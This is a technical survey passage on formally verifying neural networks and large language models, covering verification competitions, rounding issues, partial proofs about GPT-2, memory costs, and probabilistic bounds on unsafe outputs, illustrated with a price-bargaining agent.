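The only benchmark about text is safeNLP, which comes from Casadio and colleagues' work on identity questions and medical queries. It has a separate classifier of about 4,000 parameters for each kind of question. Each classifier takes a sentence embedding of 30 numbers as input, and each box of embeddings is fitted to altered versions of a sentence. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

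α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the embedding model, a much larger transformer called Sentence-BERT, and the counterexamples are lists of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. The owner of a selling agent could use one to block messages that try to manipulate the agent while it bargains. A proof about the filter would not cover the agent's reply.

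A new benchmark, Smart Turn Multimodal, is closer to a deployed conversational system. The organisers had no description of it when they published their results, but its name matches that of a publicly available network that predicts from sound and video whether a speaker has finished talking. A voice agent can use this prediction to decide when to answer. The network has about 20 million parameters and extends Pipecat's *Smart Turn v3.x*, an audio-only model with 8 million. It processes up to 8 seconds of sound with part of Whisper Tiny, a small speech-recognition transformer, and about one second of video with a second network that can pick up mouth movements and gaze.

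α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck refuted all 50 properties in this benchmark, and no other verifier settled any of them. If the benchmark does use this network, the competition included a practical model with a trained transformer inside, but nobody proved anything about it. An attack can often refute a property just by running the network many times, whereas a proof would have needed useful bounds through all 20 million parameters. It is also unclear how serious the failures are, because that depends on how much the specifications allowed the sound and video to change.

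### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

In its first year, Vibecheck finished second with 2,278.6 points, less than 3% behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as zonotopes and tuned ReLU slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound method for graphics cards that its developers think may be new. It settled 3,108 instances in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no penalties. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh.

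Bak has worked on verifiers for years and helps organise the competition, so a beginner with the same coding tool might not have done as well. But an expert can now build a competitive verifier in a couple of months, whereas α,β-CROWN grew out of a series of research papers going back to 2018. If good verifiers are this quick to write, programming effort is probably not what limits proofs about transformers. Vibecheck proved 41 more of the vision-transformer instances than PyRAT but left 89 of the 200 unsolved.

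The field was smaller a year earlier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list seven verifiers in the final ranking, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT is useful for comparing the two years because both reports list the same version of its code. It fell to fourth in 2026, behind Vibecheck and PyRAT, which had switched to a server with a graphics card.

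Better competitors were part of the reason, but NeuralSAT also had 86 penalised answers on safeNLP, which cut its score on that benchmark from about 89 to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. It may have been penalised because the organisers had tightened the rules for counterexamples after a dispute about rounding.

### Counterexamples that depend on the computer

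Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every step. The usual number format for networks keeps only about seven significant digits, so the order of the steps affects the result. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Processors add the terms of a layer in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs for the same input.

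Suppose the lowest price the seller can offer is exactly 100 dollars in real arithmetic. A verifier can then correctly prove that the price never falls below 100 dollars. But for the conversation that leads to this price, one computer might calculate 99.99999 dollars and another 100.00001, so the conversation is a counterexample only on the first.

*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025) reports that some inputs in the 2025 competition broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the scores twice, once with no tolerance for such differences and once with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of the fifth and sixth tools, NNV and nnenum.

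If a tolerance also applies to the inputs, two contradictory answers can both count as correct. In the toy network, the buyer's pressure x ranges from −1 to 1. If the rules accepted a counterexample at x = 1.00005, one verifier could prove the property for the stated range while another refuted it with an input just outside. Since 2026, the rules have required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly.

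The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX software on an ordinary processor. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output breaks the property only after the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets 10 points, but tools that reported a proof keep theirs, so two contradictory answers can both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference calculation is also rounded and isn't necessarily the correct one.

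Rounding can also make a proof wrong, because the verifier itself rounds numbers when it calculates its bounds. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain sound despite rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor, not on the graphics cards that speed up work on large networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, constructed test problems with known answers and found several numerical tolerance issues and one programming bug in widely used verifiers.

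One alternative is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) specifies properties of a network's C code, including how it rounds. The paper evaluates eight general software verifiers on 912 new test problems. Its largest network has 170,000 parameters, about twice as many as the vision transformers but far fewer than any language model.

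The owner of a bargaining agent could also ask for a safety margin. If rounding never moves the price by more than a cent, a proof that the exact price never falls below 100.01 dollars guarantees that the deployed network's price never falls below 100 dollars. If the model chooses between "accept" and "reject", the margin has to apply to their scores, because a rounding error can reverse the choice when the scores are almost equal. To guarantee that the deployed model rejects an offer, the verifier would have to prove that the score for "reject" is higher by more than rounding could change the difference between the two scores.

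## Partial proofs about GPT-2 and the cost of larger models

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as either vision transformer in the competition. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Researchers have instead proved statements about parts of GPT-2, as Ataei did for single attention heads. Most of these researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network carry out which steps of its computation.

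### Explanations as shortcuts

Understanding how a network works may reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of several numbers. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers using this method turn their explanation of the model into a verifier program that reads the weights and returns a worst-case bound. They want the bound to be tight and the computation to be short.

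Keeping a proof short conflicts with getting a tight bound. Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who knows that the attention head picks out the largest number could instead compare the scores of the 2,016 possible pairs of numbers, then bound how much the smaller numbers can distort the output. This takes far less work, but the bound is looser because it combines worst cases that may never occur together. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs and that a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation.

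The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". Trained weights deviate from any neat explanation in many small ways that follow no pattern. If 64 such deviations each shift a score by 0.1 in a random direction, they typically add up to about 0.8. Unless a proof covers each deviation individually, it must assume the worst case, a total of 6.4. The models also lacked layer normalization and small networks between attention layers, both of which GPT-2 has.

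### The token that a head attends to most

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on GPT-2 itself. Their main property is that, for one attention head and one query token, the same token must receive the most attention even when every number in a short text's embeddings changes by up to ε at once. For each of the first two layers, they used five texts of 8 tokens, which gives 480 combinations of text, head and query token.

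Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the verifier can skip it and prove only that the top token's score stays above all the others. The difficult part is the product of query and key, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues handle with polynomial zonotopes. Unlike ordinary zonotopes, these can contain squares and products of the error terms. In the earlier example that left x², no single plane could prove that the result is never negative. A polynomial zonotope keeps the square, and because the square of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0 and 1, the verifier gets the exact minimum of 0.

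To bound a whole score difference, the verifier takes the worst case of each linear term, square and product separately and adds them up. This is sound and fast, and loses little precision when ε is small. The constrained version of the method also allows equations between the error terms, for instance that the attention weights add up to one.

The table gives the share of cases in which each method certified the top token. An attack changed the top token in some cases, so the "no attack found" column is an upper limit on the true share.

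| Model and layer | ε | No attack found | Polynomial zonotopes | Intervals | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.002 | 54.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.005 | 24.6% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 62.5% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
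| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 83.1% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters. Its results come from three texts, and those for the third layer of GPT-2 small from only one.

At the two smaller radii, the method certified almost everything that could be certified in the first layer. However, according to the paper's appendix, this test starts after the first layer normalization. If so, it omits a step that greatly weakened earlier certificates, although the main text gives a way to bound that step.

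The same experiment tested a second property, that a chosen token always receives at least 20% of the attention, but the results contradict each other. At ε = 0.005, the verifier certified 85.4% of the cases, while only 44.8% survived the attack. If both figures cover the same 480 cases, the attack broke at least 195 that the verifier had certified. Zhang, Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, but a sound verifier cannot certify more cases than survive an attack. Either the two programs measured different things or the certificates for this property are wrong. The results for the top token in GPT-2 have no such conflict.

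Zhang, Huang and colleagues also checked an earlier interpretability finding that two first-layer heads attend to repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name and ε = 0.0005, the verifier certified the top token in all 60 sentences for one head and in only 1 for the other. They say that looking at single inputs cannot reveal this difference. But part of the difference was visible without any proof, because the weaker head attended to the expected word in only 36 of the unchanged sentences.

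### Why the standard bounds collapse

CROWN did better than intervals on the small models but worse on GPT-2, because of the number of products in each score. Suppose one pair of query and key numbers contributes xy to the score and another contributes −xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, so the score is always 0. CROWN bounds each product separately between its own planes, which allows each to range from −1 to 1 and the sum from −2 to 2. The interval method in this comparison first combines the query and key weights into one table, where the two contributions cancel, and gets 0.

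A head in GPT-2 adds 64 such products, each computed from 768 input numbers, so bounding them one by one ignores a lot of cancellation. Less cancellation is lost in a model with 8 numbers per token, and CROWN's better treatment of the linear terms makes up for that loss.

The second layer is harder to verify because its inputs have already passed through the first. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that in a small two-layer relative of BERT, plain intervals carried through the first layer grew to a width of about 10¹⁵, again because of the division in layer normalization. When the verifier carried polynomial zonotopes through GPT-2's first layer one operation at a time, it certified none of the cases in the second layer.

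### An estimate in place of a bound

To get past the first layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues replace everything before the head with a linear approximation around the original text. They calculate how strongly each of the layer's outputs responds to each of the 6,144 input numbers (8 tokens times 768), keep the 128 most important inputs and put everything else into a remainder. All the methods in the table used this approximation, so intervals and CROWN did better in the later layers than they would have on their own.

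The remainder also has to cover the approximation error, which depends on how much the responses can change within the allowed region. A proof needs the largest possible change. Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead measure the change at 30 sample points, take the largest value and increase it by a safety factor. But the region has more than 10¹⁸⁴⁹ corners, and there is no guarantee that any of the 30 points comes close to the one with the largest change. The percentages for the second and third layers are therefore only estimates of what a proof might give.

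The same method produced the most ambitious result, which covers all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The verifier checks whether the most probable next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same. A seller needs this property when the next token must be "reject". The verifier compares the top 20 tokens directly and estimates the rest more crudely, also by sampling. Out of 50 texts, it certified 98% at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, taking about 22 seconds per text. The attack failed to change the top token in 100%, 96% and 90% of the texts at the same ε values.

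With a safety factor of 1.5, two of these certificates were false, because the attack changed the next token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.0, and the attack no longer contradicted any certificate. This is a reasonable way to tune a test, but a factor chosen to fit 50 texts isn't guaranteed to work on others. On a small four-layer model trained for the study, the verifier certified 85% of cases in the last layer, but the attack left only 80% intact.

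A fully proved remainder is available as a fallback, but on the four-layer model it was between 75 and 2,000 times as large as the sampled one, so it would probably leave few certificates for GPT-2.

The radii are also very small. In the BERT relative, the two most similar tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.030 in at least one number, 15 times the largest radius in the next-token test. No one has measured this difference for GPT-2, but if its tokens are similarly far apart, each certificate covers only one text that a buyer could type.

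### One layer and its simplified copy

Ladner and Althoff start from real word substitutions. Interpretability researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one layer of a language model, because people can label its features, for example as "pathogen" or "workplace". An auditor who reads these labels needs to know that the copy behaves like the original, so Ladner and Althoff prove that each number in the copy's output differs from the original's by at most δ for every input in a set.

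Ideally, this set would contain every vector that can reach the layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. No verifier can carry such a set through the earlier layers of GPT-2, so researchers run the model on altered sentences, record the vectors that reach the layer, and prove the property for the convex hull of those vectors. The proof holds for that hull, but other combinations of synonyms may produce vectors outside it.

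For GPT-2's layer 1 and one type of copy, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1. Substitutions change the model's own vectors by about the same amount, so the copy's error is as large as the effect an auditor would want to see. In later layers, both the proved bound and the worst difference found by attacks were larger, so the copies do get worse, and loose bounds are not the only cause of the larger δ. Retraining one copy to lower the verifier's bounds reduced δ by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they stayed among the strongest.

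Ladner and Althoff also report results for open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. This is possible because the proofs leave out attention and cover the copies and the small networks between attention layers, which process each token separately. Longer text therefore does not make any one proof harder.

### A circuit rebuilt for the solver

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to isolate a circuit, the part of a model that makes one particular decision. In this case, the decision was whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. To extract the circuit, Somani treated the model as a graph of heads and small networks, set the contributions of most connections to zero and kept those needed for the right answer.

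The next step is to write the circuit as formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. Another formula states that the circuit gives a wrong answer for some allowed input. If the solver shows that the formulas contradict each other, the circuit is right on every allowed input. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample.

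Verification with a solver worked on a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, where each task had 128 possible inputs. It did not work at the scale of GPT-2. Solvers handle linear formulas well, but attention multiplies unknowns by each other. With GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, the formulas become too large and too nonlinear to solve.

Finding small circuits was difficult too. A quotation circuit with 17 connections made one mistake on 512 new prompts. A circuit for a nearly identical task, closing square or curly brackets, made none, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads.

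Somani therefore changed the model until a proof became possible. The initial network was the size of GPT-2 and used a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax and a variant of ReLU. Further training removed all 25 layer normalizations with almost no loss of accuracy. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens' identity and position to choose where to attend, and adjusted only the programs' weights. One of the programs was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, leading from the embeddings through the first small network and one program to the scores for the two quotation marks.

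For this circuit and a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved four properties in 67 seconds:

- The circuit scores the correct quotation mark higher on every prompt.
- Irrelevant changes to the content, within the list, do not affect the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary for at least some prompts.
- The choice stays the same when every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01.

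Once the prompt is fixed, the program's choices are fixed too, and only exact arithmetic remains. The first property needs no solver, since one could run the circuit on all 1,280 prompts, as Somani acknowledges. The fourth covers infinitely many vectors but involves only the last, linear step. If "reject" leads "accept" by 3 points, and the weights behind the two scores differ by a total of 200, then changing each number in the vector by ε can reduce the lead by at most 200ε. The decision therefore stays the same for any ε below 0.015.

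None of the four properties covers the whole model. When Somani switched off both programs, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has other ways to reach the same answer. The proof also compares only two tokens, and the full model could score a third higher. A seller with a verified circuit for "accept" and "reject" might still sell for 60 dollars because another part of the network overrides the circuit, or because the buyer writes something not on the list. Somani's solver did find a counterexample outside the list.

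### Why bounds need so much memory

Even if the bounds were tight enough, a verifier would need much more memory than running the model does. A computer running a network stores the weights and the current numbers for each token, but linear bound propagation also has to record how those numbers depend on the input. If n input numbers can vary, every bound is a formula with n coefficients.

Take GPT-2 small and a conversation of 1,000 tokens, all of which can vary. Each layer produces 1,000 × 768 = 768,000 numbers. At 4 bytes each, they occupy about 3 megabytes, and the model's weights occupy 0.5 gigabytes. Storing a lower and an upper formula for each of these numbers takes

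2 × 768,000 × 768,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.7 terabytes

for one layer. A model with 8 billion parameters, like the smaller of the two that Bergemann and colleagues trained to bargain, typically uses about 4,096 numbers per token. The same calculation gives 134 terabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the weights. If the buyer controls only 20 of the 1,000 tokens, the formulas have fewer coefficients and need about 2.7 terabytes.

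This estimate assumes that the verifier keeps all the formulas in memory at once. It can instead process them in batches and discard each batch after computing the bounds, which saves memory but takes longer. Plain intervals need only two numbers per quantity, or about 6 megabytes per layer for GPT-2 small, but they give the loosest bounds.

Tuning and splitting also increase memory use. A verifier that tunes the slopes of its relaxations stores separate slopes for each case it is working on, and branch and bound works on many cases at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured the memory used by α,β-CROWN. For a handwriting classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. The two-layer vision transformer from the competition has 0.3 megabytes of weights,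 and verifying it took 1,020 megabytes at peak, about 3,400 times as much.

### Splitting the work across accelerators

Companies train large language models on many accelerators at once because the weights do not fit on one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two multi-accelerator training techniques to verification and tested both on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Tensor parallelism divides the calculation itself, so each of two cards handles half of a layer's weights and half of the coefficients. The largest network tested had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, or about 1.07 billion parameters. Peak memory fell from 26.8 gigabytes on one card to 13.5 on each of two. The experiment tested memory use and did not prove any useful property of the network, which had no attention.

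In deeper networks, however, each card lacks information needed to choose good relaxations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use plain intervals for those steps to avoid constant communication between cards. The resulting bounds are still sound but looser. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, these bounds differed from the single-card bounds by less than a millionth with two layers, about 6 with four and about 790 with six.

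The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each card keeps half of the weights and fetches the other half of a layer just before using that layer. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. On networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. Each additional card would save less memory than the one before, because every card still holds all the coefficients.

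With branch and bound, the second technique saved almost no memory. The handwriting classifier needed 1,537 megabytes on one card and 1,541 on each of two, because the slopes took up nearly all the memory and the technique does not divide them between cards. The vision transformer's peak memory was also the same on one card as on two. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes.

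### A bound that proves something

More memory does not make the bounds useful. If the six-layer network's outputs were prices, an error of $790 would turn a true minimum of $130 into a lower bound of −$660.

*Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) studies a tighter method, which uses a kind of zonotope that can also represent non-convex sets and therefore suits softmax better. Existing versions need exponential time to turn these sets into bounds. The faster calculation the paper proposes may give bounds that are too loose for large language models.

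No amount of computation can prove a false property. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. For those sentences, a perfect verifier with unlimited memory would return a counterexample. A bargaining model may be more stable than GPT-2, and its owner needs only the price floor to hold, not every word to stay the same. But the owner would have to train the model to keep to the floor in every allowed conversation before anyone could prove that it does.

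## Probability bounds for models with billions of parameters

Some methods work on models with billions of parameters, including models as large as the ones that Bergemann and colleagues trained to bargain. These methods run the model on a fixed prompt, which for the seller is the whole conversation so far, and bound the probability that the reply breaks a rule, rather than bounding the numbers inside the network. A larger model needs more compute for each run, but its size does not in itself loosen the bounds.

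The specification therefore covers one conversation instead of the set D. It also limits the probability of an outcome instead of requiring that the outcome never occur, which suits a model that draws its tokens at random.

### Adding up the possible replies

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presented a verifier that treats the possible replies as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path from the root gives the probability of that partial reply.

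Suppose the buyer has offered 60 dollars and the seller answers with a command. The first run gives "reject" a probability of 0.60 and "offer" a probability of 0.40. Assume for simplicity that "reject" is a complete command. Rejecting the offer can't break the seller's price floor, so the chance that the seller breaks it is at most 0.40.

The verifier then runs the model on the unfinished command "offer". The next token is "120" with probability 0.75 and "95" with probability 0.05, and both complete the command. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that leave it unfinished. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.40 gives 0.30, 0.02 and 0.08.

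| | Safe | Unsafe | Unexplored | Chance of breaking the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After the first run | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 |
| After the second run | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

The chance that the seller commits to a sale below 100 dollars is 0.02 if all the unexplored replies are safe and 0.10 if they are all unsafe, so the true value must lie between the two. More runs can only move probability out of the unexplored column, so the interval never widens and the owner can stop at any time with a sound result.

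BEAVER always expands the most probable unfinished reply and stops when every unresolved reply is less probable than a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one unfinished reply per run can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. But the tolerance applies to each unresolved reply separately, so their combined probability can still be large. In the paper's worked example, the tolerance is 0.08 and the probabilities of the unresolved replies add up to 0.33.

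The verifier needs a deterministic program that checks whether a finished reply breaks the rule. For the seller, this program would compare a price with 100 dollars. Vocabularies can have about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens at each step. It counts their probability as unexplored, which keeps the bounds sound.

### Bound widths and costs on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: leaking a real email address, completing a program with insecure code, and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that push the model to misbehave. They capped replies at 16 tokens on the email task and 32 on the other two.

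They call a prompt safe if the chance of a violation is provably at most 10%, and risky if it is provably higher. By this standard, the seller in the example is safe, although it may go below its floor in up to one reply in ten.

The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the chance of a violation for two of the tasks, and the verdicts for the third.

| Model | Leaked address | Toxic text | Insecure code: risky, safe, undecided |
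|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% | 103, 54, 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% | 117, 59, 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% | 120, 19, 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% | 97, 57, 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% | 155, 25, 120 |

The largest model has some of the tightest bounds, so size is not the obstacle. The bounds depend much more on how many plausible ways there are to phrase the output. An email address is short and has few plausible alternatives, and BEAVER needed an average of 19 runs and 3.5 seconds per prompt. Free text spreads its probability over many phrasings. BEAVER needed 538 runs for toxic text and 1,139 for insecure code, which took about two minutes per prompt in both cases. Since the verifier can work on 32 prompts at once, a whole task took less than 25 minutes on one accelerator (two accelerators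 for the largest model).

Narrowing the bounds takes many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the average gap between the bounds was 39 percentage points after 219 runs, 25 after 1,161 and 15 after 6,126. The discarded tokens alone account for about 2 points on the two free-text tasks. With these settings, a seller that wrote free text could rarely get a certificate that it goes below its floor less than once in 1,000 replies.

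BEAVER still does much better than sampling, which draws complete replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Sampling also gives sound bounds, but each reply takes one model run per token, and drawing the same reply twice adds no information. On toxic text, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as sampling did across the five models, with less than a quarter of the runs.

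A seller's command is about as short as an email address, which should help, but any private reasoning before it is far too long to explore this way. For two models that reason first, Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and bounded the answer that followed each one. With the 14-billion-parameter model, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. Because the reasoning was sampled, any conclusion about a prompt as a whole is statistical, even though the bounds for each sampled piece are deterministic.

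### Proving that a rare failure exists

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on failures that sampling would almost never find. In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive. Sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answer. From this result, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, put the chance of a harmful answer between 0 and 5.2% with 95% confidence. Their method raised the lower bound to about 4 in 10 million.

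The method explores the same kind of tree as BEAVER but looks for harm. It compares the model's internal vectors on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm. It then expands partial answers that point in this direction and are reasonably probable. If the direction is a poor guide, the search wastes runs, but the bound stays sound because it adds up only the probabilities of harmful answers that the search has found. (As printed, the last phase of the algorithm does not remove a harmful answer after counting it, so it could count the same answer twice. An implementation has to prevent this.)

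The lower bound is deterministic, while the upper bound comes from sampling and holds with 95% confidence. Both apply to one prompt and one choice of sampling settings. The two bounds can be very far apart. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar question, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion and the upper bound was about 26%.

For the seller, such a lower bound could prove that the agent sometimes accepts 60 dollars, but not that it rarely does. BEAVER bounds the probability from both sides and may also be better at finding failures. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the lower-bound method and tested it on 50 prompts per task with the same budget as BEAVER. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, the lower-bound method certified 20 of the 50 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

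### Exact answers for a shortened tree

Model checking is an older technique that computes whether a system with finitely many states can reach a bad state, or how likely it is to do so. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to the tree of a language model's possible continuations. To keep the tree small, the method retains only the most probable tokens at each step, until these cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability of an event in this smaller tree.

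In one test, Mistral-7B continued the sentence "The player won because" for five tokens. At each step, the tree kept enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15 tokens. The full tree had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 3.65%.

This result is deterministic but exact only for the shortened tree. Each step can drop 20% of the remaining probability, so after five steps the tree may cover as little as a third of the total probability (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), or less if the limit of 15 tokens is reached first. The dropped probability goes to a placeholder state that does not count as a violation. Therefore, 3.65% is a lower bound for the full model, and a result of zero would not show that an event is impossible.

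Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb measured the effect of the token limit on a two-token continuation by Gemma-2B. Raising the limit from 9 tokens to 32,000 increased the probability from 0.4% to 0.5%, and the number of states from 499 to 9,637. If they counted the dropped probability as unexplored, as BEAVER does, they would also get an upper bound.

### A vote over altered messages

Randomized smoothing covers more than one input, but its guarantee applies to a vote over the model's answers, not to the model itself. The system makes many random variants of a message, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. Changing a few words of the message affects only some of the variants, so the returned answer stays the same if its majority is large enough.

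Suppose the buyer's message has ten words, and each variant keeps three of them at random and hides the other seven. If the buyer changes one word, 70% of the variants hide it and stay the same, so the share of votes for "reject" can fall by at most 30 percentage points. If it was 95%, it is still at least 65%, and "reject" wins. If the buyer changes two words, only 47% of the variants stay the same and the share could fall to 42%, so the certificate covers any change to one word but not to two.

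*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to ChatGPT-3.5. The method first shortens the text to its most important words, then replaces the hidden words with synonyms and discards variants whose meaning has drifted. With 1,000 variants per text, the paper reports that the answer stays the same despite an average of 1.58 changed words in film reviews, 3.51 in news articles and 1.16 in maths problems. The method requires only the model's answers, so a customer can use it on a closed model. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, because the 1,000 variants are only a sample of all possible ones.

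Even this guarantee has gaps. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word makes a variant identical to the original variant. But synonyms of "cheap" differ from synonyms of "expensive", so a hidden word still affects the text the model reads. The extended version, *CluCERT* (2025), also shows that the calculation replaces a worst-case factor with the observed share of votes, which is justified only if the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a variant keeps one of the changed words. The reported numbers are therefore better read as estimates.

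To get this protection, an owner would also have to deploy the vote, which means running the model many times for each decision. The certificate would cover a buyer who changes one or two words of a particular message, but not one who writes a new message.

### The buyer's next message

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that sound verification of a language model's output distribution is "both possible and practical". They reason that a language model defines a probability for every reply, and that many failures are improbable replies, which sampling seldom reveals. Their bounds also apply to the model's weights, so they still hold after someone downloads an open model and removes its filters. Others can recompute the bounds before using the model.

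For a single prompt, BEAVER's bounds can fairly be called "verification" because they are proved, apart from small numerical differences. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same calculation, 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts changed because the software returned slightly different probabilities. However, a verifier for the seller must cover every message a buyer might send, which BEAVER does not attempt.

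Under the greedy rule, each prompt has exactly one reply, and generating that reply shows whether it breaks the floor. In the greedy test with Qwen3-4B, BEAVER needed an average of 17 runs for toxic text and 27 for insecure code, about as many as it takes to generate one reply, and left no prompt undecided. The method removes the uncertainty about which reply the model will draw, but not about what the buyer will write.

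A bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts, even very similar ones. When Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb replaced "player" in their test sentence with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of male-leaning text changed considerably. There are also far too many possible messages to check one by one at about four seconds per prompt, the rate BEAVER reached on toxic text.

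Researchers can instead sample prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 from a large set of adversarial prompts for each task and concluded, with 95% confidence, that each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the privacy prompts. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but for some models the lower limit is 27% on insecure code and 14% on toxic text. *Lumos* (2025) samples whole conversations. One of its specifications uses 1,000 three-turn conversations to certify, with 95% confidence, how often a model refuses harmful requests throughout the conversation. Another chooses each question based on the model's previous response. These results are averages over a chosen distribution, so, like ordinary test results, they do not show how often a model would fail for a buyer who searches for a weakness.

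*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) considers an opponent who adapts over several turns. If each reply is safe with probability at least 0.95 whatever the opponent has written, then the first ten replies are all safe with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For 20 replies, the bound falls to about 0.36. If the guarantee is only 0.90 per reply, the bound is about 0.35 after ten replies.

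The condition "whatever the opponent has written" is difficult to meet. The formal guarantee in Liu, Chong and colleagues' experiments covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, and they estimate the worst-case probabilities by sampling. For GPT-4o, multiplying the per-turn probabilities gave a bound of 0.20 after ten turns, and their refined method gave 0.32. One of the refinements, as stated, cannot improve the bound. It assumes that every turn, in every safe state, keeps the conversation safe with probability at least β, so β cannot be higher than the worst-case per-turn probability it is meant to improve on.

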